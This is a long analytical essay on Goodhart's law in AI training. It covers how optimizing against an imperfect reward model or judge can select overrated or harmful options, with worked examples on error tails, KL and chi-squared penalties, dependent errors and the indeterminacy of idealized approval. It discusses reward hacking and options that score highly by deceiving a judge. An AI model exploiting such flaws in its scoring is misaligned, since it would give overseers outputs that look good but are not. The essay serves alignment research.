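The construction moves a little probability to extremely high scores. For the Student-t judge, P(U > t) is about 0.024/t³. Suppose scores above a million become frequent enough to make up one output in 150,000. Those outputs have an average score of 1.5 million, so the overall average rises by 10. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the log of the factor by which it grew. That factor is almost 3 × 10¹⁴, but its log is only 33, so the divergence is only about 0.0002. With normal errors, the same divergence could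 raise the average score by at most 0.02.

The true value V is normally distributed in this example, so a KL divergence of 0.0002 can shift its average by at most 0.02 in either direction. A small KL divergence therefore limits the average harm when V has light tails, but it does not ensure that a higher score reflects a higher V. If V has a heavy lower tail, meaning that terrible options are not so rare, the limit on harm disappears, because the same construction applied to −V can make expected V arbitrarily low.

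No actual judge gives scores of a million standard deviations, but with scores around a thousand, the same gain of 10 still requires a divergence of only 0.12. Kwa and colleagues note that a model that reads texts of limited length has bounded scores, so in practice "heavy-tailed" means that a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well up to sufficiently large values. They also show that the construction extends from distributions of scores to language models that write text one token at a time.

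A penalty of β times the KL divergence works well if the errors have a light enough tail. The factor e^(U/β) in its ideal solution splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), so when V and X are independent, V is reweighted as if there were no error. For a standard normal V, the new average is exactly 1/β, which grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for errors whose tails are, again, lighter than every exponential. With the double-exponential judge, the average score becomes infinite as β falls to 0.34, by which point expected V has reached only 1/0.34, the same 2.9 as before. With the Student-t judge, there is no ideal solution at any β, because a tiny chance of an enormous score always outweighs the penalty.

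Training would not necessarily find such solutions. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other solutions also score highly, and they think that under a fixed penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for V to rise. They are more pessimistic about methods that hold the divergence at a set level. A model trained that way can improve its typical answers, produce overrated answers more often, or make its overrated answers more extreme. With heavy tails, the last option raises the average score while adding almost no divergence, and once scores are large, the model can score higher by giving up some quality to make those answers even more extreme. They expect V to end up near the baseline, though their argument is informal.

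### The chi-squared alternative

The ratio q/p is how many times as likely an output is under the new distribution q as under the starting distribution p. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from q, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The distribution that raised the score by 10 with a KL divergence of 0.0002 has a chi-squared divergence of nearly two billion.

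Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to prove a guarantee that requires neither light tails nor independence. Let r be the correlation between U and V over the starting distribution, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof uses the fact that, in standard units, U − rV has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from p to q can change its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any gain in U beyond that limit must come from V.

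This guarantee is weak because it assumes so little about the errors. If developers keep only the top fraction f of outputs, the chi-squared divergence is 1/f − 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, keeping the top tenth guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations in V, whereas the actual gain with normal errors is 1.58. Keeping the top thirtieth guarantees no gain. The bound also depends on forbidding large increases in probability, so it is most useful when the starting model already produces good options fairly often.

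Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. The starting model scored 16.37 on the gold standard. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered far less than whether the penalty compared the patients' resulting states or only the individual doses. In these experiments, a well-chosen penalty helped, but the results are modest evidence for preferring chi-squared to KL.

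### Which tail is heavier?

None of these theorems shows whether a real judge's errors have a heavier tail than idealized approval does, and people who accept the mathematics disagree about this.

Some expect large errors to be more common than large true values. Measures often fail once they become targets, as Goodhart's law describes, and many stay useful only because people notice when they stop working and repair them. AI systems that exploit flaws in their scoring often reach very high scores. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested, but they consider them a real possibility in future models because so many quantities in the world are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that feedback can generate power laws when a system changes the environment in which people judge it. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how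 far users' tastes drift toward whatever they are shown. Over random settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction available was 56,539.

Others reply that true value may be just as heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose proper goal is profit, which is known to have heavy tails. If V is heavy-tailed and the errors are normal, high scores are more trustworthy than moderate ones. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed priors, the right correction to a large observation shrinks toward zero in inverse proportion to the observation's size. If both tails are equally heavy, the expected true value is half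 the score, as it is for two equal normal distributions, but the score of any given top option is likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error.

The distribution of scores cannot show whether large errors are more common than large true values. Suppose the score U is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, both with variance 1, and that one of them is normal and the other is Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. The scores have the same distribution whichever one is normal, and their correlation with the true values is 0.71 in both cases. Yet at a score of 10, the expected true value is 0.4 if V is normal and 9.6 if X is normal. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check how good the high-scoring options are.

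A light-tailed score U is not conclusive either, because V and X can both have heavy tails that offset each other. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may well happen. If a judge rates every plan from 1 to 10, including a few that would be ruinous, the scores have no tail, but the error for a ruinous plan with an ordinary rating is about as large as the harm. The upper tail of X is then the lower tail of V, so the errors are far from independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their argument speculative because their theorems on tails assume independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi use an example to show that when X depends on V, expected V can fall all the way to its minimum.

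### Choosing a moderate score

When expected V rises and then falls with the score, the best choice is an option with a moderate score. A developer choosing from a million options rated by the Student-t judge can expect a true value of 2.3 from an option scoring about 3.3, compared with 0.12 from the top scorer. In this case, shrinking each score to its expected true value changes the ranking, even though the errors have the same distribution for every option.

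A cap does nearly as well and is simpler. If the developer treats all scores above 3 as equal and picks one of those options at random, the expected true value is 2.1. Kwa and colleagues also observe that a bounded reward prevents the return to baseline, but they warn that it causes problems when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards has no extra incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

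El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest the more cautious rule of selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the ordinary correlation. When r is 0.9, this means keeping about the top half. For the Student-t judge, the top half has an average true value of only about 0.8, so following the rule gives up most of the available gain.

The right stopping point depends on the tail of the error distribution, and a wrong guess about the tail in either direction lowers the expected true value. If the errors are actually normal, a developer who settles for a score of 3.3 gets an expected true value of 2.7 instead of the 4.4 expected from the top scorer. A score near 4 is a reasonable compromise among the three judges, with expected true values of 3.2, 2.7 and 2.0. But calculating that compromise requires knowing the three candidate distributions exactly, and the judges agree so closely at scores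 below 3 that ordinary cases provide little evidence about which distribution is correct.

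## What happens when the errors depend on the kind of option?

Most of the results so far about strong selection assume that the error X is independent of the true value V. Under that assumption, a judge is as likely to overrate a disastrous plan by 5 points as an excellent one, and selection can never lower expected V. If the errors depend on the kind of option, neither statement has to hold, and optimization can be harmful even when every tail is light.

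One objection to the theorems on independent errors is that they leave out the danger people usually have in mind. A measure works in the domain that led someone to choose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to true value or even opposed to it. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would mean very little in a world where lifelike dolls far outnumber humans. An expert who reads a research proposal normally forms a sound opinion of it, unless the proposal manipulates its reader with superhuman skill. Independent noise is a poor model of the expert's mistake in that case. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that independence seems to fail in practice and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their result false.

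### Noise and extrapolation

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches options where the relation between estimate and true value differs from the ordinary one. In basketball, a very tall person is probably not the best player available, which is the regressional effect. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, so the usual link between height and ability did not apply to him. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes the two effects by noting that if U and V are jointly normal, the regressional shortfall remains but the extremal failure disappears.

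Demski and Garrabrant relate this distinction to interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation estimates a value inside the range of the data, where noise makes the answer imprecise but the pattern still holds. Extrapolation extends the pattern beyond the data, where it may not hold.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the judge has learned a simplified version of the true relation, which does no harm until selection moves far enough from the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, although extra length eventually stops helping.

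Some invented numbers show how little warning there may be. Let f be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

V = f − 0.02f³.

If f is normally distributed over ordinary answers, the best straight-line estimate is U = 0.94f, and its correlation with V is 0.999. The longest of a million ordinary answers has an f of about 4.9 and a V of about 2.5, so selection still works well. The true value V peaks at f = 4.1 and falls to zero at f = 7.1, which only about one ordinary answer in a trillion exceeds. But someone who wants a high score can write an answer with f = 10, which scores 9.4 and has a true value of −10.

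The second way is a change of regime, in which the judge has learned the correct relation for the region it was trained on, but a different one applies elsewhere. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, V equals U plus one constant up to some score a, and U plus another constant above it. The judge could not learn the second constant from any amount of data below a. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds faster than they were built for.

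A Bayesian correction could in principle allow for both possibilities, but, as described earlier, a wide enough search tends to find the options the prior gets wrong. Demski and Garrabrant add that no one could trust a human's judgment of such heavily optimized proposals either, so the problem would remain even for a judge that copied human judgment perfectly. That judge would have no error relative to H, what people actually approve of, but the gap between H and V could still be enormous for a proposal designed to exploit it.

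### Two features that usually go together

Suppose that every option has two features, a and b, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95. Only a matters, so V = a, but the judge scores the average of the two:

U = (a + b)/2.

A judge could easily end up like this, since training methods that penalize large weights tend to divide the weight between such similar features. The variance of U is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95)/4, or 0.975, and its covariance with V is also 0.975. Their correlation is therefore √0.975, or 0.987, which is higher than any judge is likely to achieve in practice.

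The optimizer's curse doesn't affect this judge over ordinary options. The judge's error is (b − a)/2, which is uncorrelated with the score, so the expected true value at any score is the score itself. An ordinary option that scores 5 has a true value of 5, give or take 0.16. Only about one ordinary option in five million scores that high, but a developer who found one by sampling could trust its score.

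Suppose an optimizer builds an option with a = 0 and b = 10. It also scores 5, but its true value is 0, the same as an average option's. Among ordinary options with a = 0, b has a standard deviation of 0.31, so a value of 10 is 32 standard deviations out. No feasible amount of sampling would produce such an option, but building one may still be easy. If a unit of b takes less effort than a unit of a, an optimizer that maximizes only U will put all its effort into b. If it can also increase b by reducing a, it may arrive at a = −5 and b = 20, which scores 7.5 and is far worse than a random choice. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a related model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimizing a score that ignores some features drives those features to their lowest possible values.

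The correlation of 0.95 describes how a and b vary together among ordinary options, but it doesn't limit which combinations are possible. This example also fits another category in Garrabrant's taxonomy, causal Goodhart, because it relies on raising b directly, which has no effect on a. He describes a similar case that requires only sampling. U and V are again correlated normal variables, but no options exist outside a large circle centered on the average. At first, more sampling finds options with higher U and higher V. Eventually it finds options near the circle's rightmost point, where U is as high as possible and V is zero.

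If the correlation is 0.9 and the circle has a radius of 5, the trend line meets the circle at a score U of about 3.7 and a true value V of about 3.3. Reaching that point takes somewhat more than 10,000 draws. Beyond it, the circle forces V down as U rises. An option that scores 4.9 can have a true value of at most 1, but finding one would take well over 10²⁰ draws. With light tails and a boundary this far out, blind sampling would in practice never reach the harmful region, but an optimizer that can move along the boundary could get there quickly.

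### One bad option in a hundred

Extremal failure can also occur under weaker optimization, such as a best-of-100 search, if the ordinary distribution already contains a few options of the wrong kind.

Suppose that 99 in 100 options are ordinary. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge's scores equal their true values. The remaining one in 100 is bad, with a true value of −2, but has some feature that raises its score. Scores in this group are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Across all options, the correlation between score and true value is 0.88, about the same as for the judges in the earlier examples.

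Of 10,000 options, about 9,900 will be normal, and their highest score will average 3.85. The other 100 or so will be bad, and their highest score will average 5.5, which is 2.5 above their mean of 3. The highest-scoring option overall will therefore nearly always be a bad one.

| Options searched | Chance that the winner is bad | Winner's average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.2 |
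| 100 | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 96% | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | −2.0 |

A little optimization helps here but more does harm, even though no distribution has a heavy tail and the judge makes no mistakes about 99% of the options.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. The odds that an option with score u is bad equal the odds before anyone sees the score, 1 to 99, multiplied by how much more common that score is among bad options than among normal ones. For two normal distributions whose means differ by 3, that ratio is

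e^(3u − 4.5).

At a score of 3, the ratio is about 90, so the odds that the option is bad are close to even. At a score of 4, the odds are 18 to 1 that it is bad, and at 5 they are 367 to 1. Light tails make this worse because scores of 5 are so rare among normal options that almost any other explanation for such a score becomes more likely.

The harm depends on which options receive the errors. If the same errors were assigned at random, one option in 100 would be overrated by about 5 points whatever its true value. The winner among 10,000 options would still come from the overrated group, but it would also have to beat the rest of that group, so its true value would average about 1.8. The theorem on light-tailed errors applies to this version, so more searching would raise expected V without limit. In the original version, all the bad options are equally bad, so competition among them selects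 only for the size of the error.

### How the tails change the odds

*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) works out the general version of this problem for business strategies. An AI system picks the strategy with the highest apparent return, and some fraction η of the available strategies are unethical, meaning that customers or regulators might later impose a cost that the system has not counted. The paper's example comes from a 2018 newspaper report that several British car insurers quoted higher premiums to a fictitious driver named Mohammed Smith than to an otherwise identical John Smith. If unethical strategies would be just as profitable as ethical ones after the hidden cost, their apparent returns must have a higher average, by some amount Δ. Their apparent returns usually also have a larger spread, by a factor of 1 + γ, because the hidden costs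 vary.

The paper then asks how much the search multiplies the odds of picking an unethical strategy, compared with picking at random. If returns are normally distributed, the multiplier grows without limit as the number of strategies increases, provided that either Δ or γ is positive. However small η is, a wide enough search almost certainly ends with an unethical strategy. For exponential and log-normal returns, a larger spread has the same effect. If returns follow a power law whose tail falls as 1/x^ν, the multiplier approaches a finite limit:

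(1 + γ)^ν.

When ν is 7, a 5% larger spread multiplies the odds by only 1.4 in the limit, while a 50% larger spread multiplies them by 17. When ν is 3, as it is for the Student-t judge described earlier, a 20% larger spread multiplies the odds by 1.7. A higher average makes no difference in the limit, because a fixed advantage becomes negligible compared with the returns at the top.

The preprint *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (2019) reports simulations with 10,000 strategies, one in ten of them unethical. The table shows how often the best-looking strategy was unethical under a normal distribution and under a Student-t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which has a fairly mild power-law tail.

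| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Student-t returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Spread larger by 20% | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that heavy-tailed errors are dangerous, because in both cases heavy tails dilute any systematic difference between options. Dilution returns expected V to baseline when good options really are better, but it also keeps the search from favoring bad options that look better. With light tails, strong selection exploits even a small systematic difference, so the result depends on whether that difference favors good or bad options. If the two groups' tails differ in kind, however, the group with the heavier tail eventually dominates the selection, even if it is a rare group of bad options.

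The conclusion therefore relies on the assumption that unethical strategies look better. Beale and colleagues advise owners of AI systems that if returns are not fat-tailed, the "optimal" strategies are likely to be unethical whatever the value of η. But the same mathematics gives the opposite result if unethical strategies look slightly worse and their returns have the same spread. If returns are normal, one strategy in ten is unethical, and the unethical ones average 0.5 lower, then a strategy with a return of 4 has only about a 1% chance of being unethical. A modest penalty on a suspicious kind of option could then be very effective. It would be less reliable if the judge's errors also varied more for that kind, because with normal distributions a larger spread eventually outweighs any fixed penalty.

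Beale and colleagues suggest using the principle to find bad strategies. A developer who can't check every strategy by hand can check the top few hundred, where bad ones should be over-represented, and change the search based on what they find. This check is better for finding kinds of bad strategies than for measuring the risk that the best strategy is unethical. In the simulation with normal returns and both advantages, an average of only 39% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, while the single best strategy was unethical 87% of the time. In the preprint, they also fit a model of the tails to those 200 strategies, which gives a much closer average estimate of 90%, although individual estimates can vary widely.

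### How much harm dependence can do

Two papers by El-Mhamdi and his coauthors examine how far expected V can fall. The case where V and X are jointly normal is reassuring. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, given earlier, the covariance of V and X changes how steeply expected V rises with the score. For the judge with a correlation of 0.9 and independent errors, the slope was 0.81. With the same variances, a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.96, and a covariance of +0.2 lowers it to 0.73. Negative covariance helps because the judge then tends to underrate good options, so an option needs an even higher true value to score well.

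In this case, selection can lower expected V only if U and V are negatively correlated over ordinary cases. Any developer who measured the correlation would notice this.

Without joint normality, a positive correlation gives no such assurance. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error is never smaller than some value η, and the chance that it exceeds a larger value x is

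P(X > x | V) = e^(−V·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where b is above 2. Good options rarely have large errors, but options with a true value near zero often do. Averaged over all options, the errors follow a power law, and P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). The average true value of the options with errors above x turns out to be given by the same expression. So if one option in a million has an error above some size, the average true value of those options is one millionth. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that expected V among the highest scorers falls to zero in the same way, which is the lowest value it can take.

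The judge can still look excellent on ordinary cases. With η = 0.1 and b = 4, the errors have a standard deviation of less than 0.09, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.996 between scores and true values over those cases. About one option in 20,000 scores above 10, and these options have an average true value of 10.7. About one in 16 million scores above 25, and their average true value is 0.006. Compared with a random choice, selecting options that score above 10 therefore raises expected V more than tenfold, while selecting those that score above 25 reduces it to less than a hundredth.

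Tails also play a different role here than in the independent case. At any fixed true value above zero, the errors in this example are lighter-tailed than any exponential, and the power law arises only from mixing options of different quality. A judge could therefore have light-tailed errors on good, average and poor options, each tested separately, and still fail in this way. A larger b gives the errors a lighter tail overall but makes expected V fall faster as the threshold rises, because the few remaining large errors occur on even worse options.

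El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that there may be no floor at all. In their construction, −V is exponential, so true values range from 0 down to minus infinity and average −1. At every level of V, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so a developer who checked the judge's bias and its typical accuracy would find nothing wrong at any level. Only the tail changes. The error density falls as a power law with exponent

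4 + 1/(1 − V),

which is 5 for the best options and approaches 4 for the worst. Since a lower exponent means a heavier tail, the worst options are the most likely to have extreme errors, and expected V falls without limit as selection becomes stronger.

This theorem shows that harm can be unlimited even when the errors have zero bias and constant variance, but it doesn't show that the harm arrives quickly. The exponents for different options are close together and very bad options are rare, so the very bad options dominate only at enormous scores. A rough calculation from the construction suggests that when the threshold is a million times the typical size of an error, the average true value is still only about −3 or −4. It would fall to −10 only at a threshold of about 10⁴³ times that size. With a search of 1,000 options, the example in which one option in 100 is bad does more damage than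 this construction, although its harm has a limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender, described earlier, is a less abstract example of dependent errors. Each candidate algorithm has a single setting, which controls how far it shifts its recommendations after each reply from the user. The designers' measure gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight compared with the pull of past recommendations. A setting of 0.19 scored highest on this measure, but the setting that was actually best, 0.31, would have given users 57 times as much satisfaction.

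The measure and the true satisfaction are both fixed functions of the setting, so repeating the measurement would give the same error. Part of the 57-fold loss comes from how the simulation defines satisfaction. Satisfaction becomes very large only when a recommendation matches the user's current taste almost exactly, so a slightly wrong setting can lose nearly all of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

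### When a more accurate judge chooses worse options

Kwa and colleagues show by example that when errors depend on V, strong selection may not raise expected V without limit, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Those conditions are enough when the errors are independent of V. In the example, V is standard normal and the judge makes errors only about middling options. The error is normal with a variance of 4 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

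When the score is very high, either the true value is that high or a middling option has received a large error. Because the errors have twice the standard deviation of V, the second explanation becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the score rises. Middling options have true values between −1 and 1, so selection can then gain at most about 1.

Kwa and colleagues state that expected V tends to 0 in this example, but the correct limit is 1. Among middling options with score u, the true value has a density proportional to e^(−5V²/8 + uV/4). As u grows, the uV/4 term concentrates this density near V = 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, because a better option needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The counterexample still works because expected V stays bounded.

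| Score | Expected V, errors only for middling options | Expected V, same errors for all options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

The last column describes a judge that makes normal errors with a variance of 4 about every option. It is less accurate, with a correlation of 0.45 over ordinary cases instead of 0.52, and less useful at moderate scores, but it makes better choices at high scores. The only difference between the judges' errors is that this one also misjudges very good and very bad options. When errors are independent of V, an excellent option can be overrated too, which helps it compete with overrated middling ones. It gets no such help from a judge that scores excellent options exactly right. The success of independent light-tailed errors therefore depends on the judge overrating the best options as readily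 as mediocre ones.

The developer of the more accurate judge could avoid the problem if they knew where the errors occur. Any option scoring above 4 is almost certainly a middling one with a large error, while an option scoring just under 2 has a fair chance of deserving its score. The developer could not learn this from the raw scores alone.

### Which kinds of option attract the largest errors?

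The heavy-tailed judges of the previous section can also be described as accurate about most kinds of option and very noisy about a few, because a Student-t error is equivalent to a normal error whose standard deviation varies from one option to the next. Strong selection then favors the noisy kinds. In the previous section, the noise was independent of V, so those kinds were no better or worse than average, and expected V returned to baseline. The same process is harmful if the noisy kinds are worse than average and beneficial if they are better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that over-optimizing the measure tends to select the true values at which the errors have the thickest tail.

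For any particular judge, which options receive the largest errors matters more than how large the errors are on average. One reason to expect those options to be bad is that a plan can score highly by deceiving the judge or imitating the signs of quality, which takes effort away from improving the plan. Kwa and colleagues suspect something similar happens in language models, where outputs with high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard. They use this to explain how optimization can lower true quality even if a reward model's errors are light-tailed. They also raise the possibility of building reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that the highest-scoring outputs would be no worse than others.

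However, the effect can go in either direction. A judge may be most uncertain about original work, some of which is excellent. Developers can also train a judge to give low scores to anything unfamiliar, which would make it miss some excellent options but keep the strangest ones from being chosen. To tell whether a given kind of option is better or worse than average, we need to know its true value, and for the strangest options there may be no definite answer to what people would approve of on reflection.

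## Is there a settled fact about idealized approval in extreme cases?

The error X is the estimate minus V, so it has a definite value only if V does. But people who agree about nearly every ordinary option may disagree about an extreme one, and even one person might reach different answers by reflecting in different ways.

### Agreement on ordinary cases

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies Lewis's argument to surveys of national happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. The word "happiness" still means something, since everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander's explanation is that the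 word covers several correlated properties, and that children learn it from cases like these two, where the properties are all high or all low.

Such cases do not determine how much weight each property should get. One child's concept of happiness may lean toward life satisfaction and another's toward positive emotion. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness, but they would disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. There may be no further fact about happiness for either concept to get wrong, whereas in Lewis's basketball example there is a fact about who plays best, and height is an imperfect guide to it.

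Alexander thinks the same is true of moral theories. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, partly because a theory has to fit those judgments to seem plausible. But their ideal worlds have almost nothing in common. He doubts that "tails coming apart" is a strong enough image for this. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a utilitarian ideal such as a universe of matter converted into euphoric nervous tissue would be an abomination to a religious believer. He instead compares the theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of the map. Someone who has always judged by all the theories at once may find every theory's ideal world repugnant.

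In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated everywhere, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If so, people with different concepts of happiness would disagree about ordinary lives too. But even if a person has to trade one for the other, the two could still be positively correlated across a population in which health and security raise both. The argument about moral theories doesn't depend on this example.

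### More facts, more time, more people

The definition of V calls for better information and good reflection, but doesn't specify how much of either or how to combine different people's answers. In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether anything could settle such choices. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which he thinks would require something like a galaxy-sized brain. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. If value is whatever the idealized self approves of, there is no independent standard for judging whether the extra information gave him insight or replaced his values with alien ones.

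The same difficulty arises with small amounts of information. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but will regard it as enlightening after reading it. Defining the idealized altruist as "better informed" leaves open whether they have read it.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections to ideal-advisor theories in the 1990s. Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgment of another. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a remedy he considered. The advisor lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But the advisor might then be unable to judge the remembered lives properly, or might go mad. In Norlin's (1995) review,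 Rosati's version of the objection concerns a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would need a psychology so changeable that the advisor would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply if "full information" means only what the person is capable of knowing. This defends the theory by using a more modest idealization, which may give different answers. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a problem that remains even with full information. A fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. An equally informed self could have remained unconverted,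 and would want different things.

What a person would approve of after reflection may depend on when the reflection stops. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each moment has a different idealized self, and these selves may give conflicting advice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the result depends on time and defines reflective endorsement relative to the person's preferences at a chosen end time. Carlsmith suspects that the order of experiences matters too. He also finds every stopping point arbitrary, because he sees no reason to choose ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years over a hundred copies, or over a billion years.

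We could let people choose their own idealization procedure, but they are often as torn about procedures as about anything else. Asking which procedure they would choose if idealized is circular. Almost any process could also pass that test, since brainwashing can produce someone who approves of having been brainwashed. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with each slightly improved self choosing the next step. The commenter expects this to work well for obvious improvements but then to leave hard questions about which idealization is best.

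Estimating humanity's idealized approval also requires choosing how to combine different people's preferences. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity can offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the result can differ from a majority vote. People's views may also diverge as they reflect, before those views are combined. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares people today to walkers who have gone 10 metres from the same starting point. They are still close together whatever directions they took, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles.

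Stronger optimization widens such differences. People who equate well-being with pleasure and people who equate it with satisfied preferences both value good health, since health usually brings pleasure and satisfies preferences. Forethought expects this agreement to break down as technology allows people to pursue each goal more directly. For example, the life with the most pleasure might be one of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

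### What becomes of the error?

One view is that V has a definite value for every extreme option, which the estimate gets wrong. The error is then defined everywhere, so the earlier results on tails and dependence apply unchanged. On this view, the developer's problem is ignorance, which better evidence or more careful reflection could in principle reduce.

If there is no single fact about idealized approval for some options, U − V has no definite value for those options, and a theorem about expected V doesn't apply to them. An optimizer will still return the option with the highest score, but which option that is may depend on accidents of the judge's training. More data about idealized approval would not help, because these options have no definite idealized approval to measure. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and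 *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) allows that several endpoints of reflection may be equally coherent.

Carlsmith points out that indeterminacy can have limits. Some people are definitely bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary, and none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote his resources to eating bricks. We could therefore treat V as the range from the lowest to the highest approval that any acceptable procedure gives. If the range for a plan is −2 to 5, a score of 8 is too high by at least 3, while a score of 4 is neither right nor wrong. On this view, an optimizer can still make definite mistakes, but a developer would have to know the range to avoid them.

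The remaining view treats each procedure as its own target. Let F be a person's approval of an option after learning every fact about it that can be learned without living it, and let L be the approval of someone who has also lived it. Then

U − F = (U − L) + (L − F).

Even a judge that estimates L perfectly has an error of L − F relative to F, which is the disagreement between the two procedures. An optimizer that picks the option one procedure rates highest could therefore do no better than baseline, or do harm, by the standard of the other. Whether this happens depends on the values of L − F among the highest-scoring options.

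### The best of a million by another standard

Suppose that F and L are jointly normal with means of 0, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation of 0.95. If we choose the option with the highest L out of a million, its L averages 4.86 and its F averages 0.95 × 4.86, or about 4.6. Only about two options in a million have an F that high, and choosing by F directly would raise the average F by only 0.24. If the chosen option's L is exactly 4.86, the chance that its F is below 4 is about one in 40.

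An imperfect judge does not change this much. If its scores correlate 0.9 with L and its error is independent of both L and F, the candidate it scores highest out of a million averages 4.4 on L and 4.2 on F, so someone who thinks the developers chose the wrong idealization loses little from that choice.

This reassurance depends on joint normality, which rules out any special kind of option on which the procedures disagree. Carlsmith describes a machine so blissful that people who try it come to see time in it as the highest good, even if they previously cared more about other things. Suppose that one option in 1,000 is a life in such a machine. These lives average 3 on L, with a standard deviation of 1. For each of them, F equals −L, because the more highly a machine's users come to value it, the less it appeals to people who haven't tried it. For all other options, F and L are standard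 normal with a correlation of 0.97.

The correlation over all options is still 0.95. But the option with the highest L out of a million is now a machine life about 99.9% of the time, and on average it scores 6.2 on L and −6.2 on F. With only 100 options, the winner is an ordinary life more than 90% of the time, so weak selection would rarely reveal this gap between L and F.

Sobel's "better off dead" objection suggests another way that idealizations could systematically disagree. An idealized self used to a far better existence might view ordinary life as we would view our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it is not worth living. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replies that this judgment may come from people's habit of weighing losses about two to two and a half times as heavily as gains. He argues that a proper extrapolation would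 have to remove this habit because it leads to inconsistent preferences. An idealization that keeps the habit and one that removes it could agree about small changes but disagree about whether an ordinary life is worth living.

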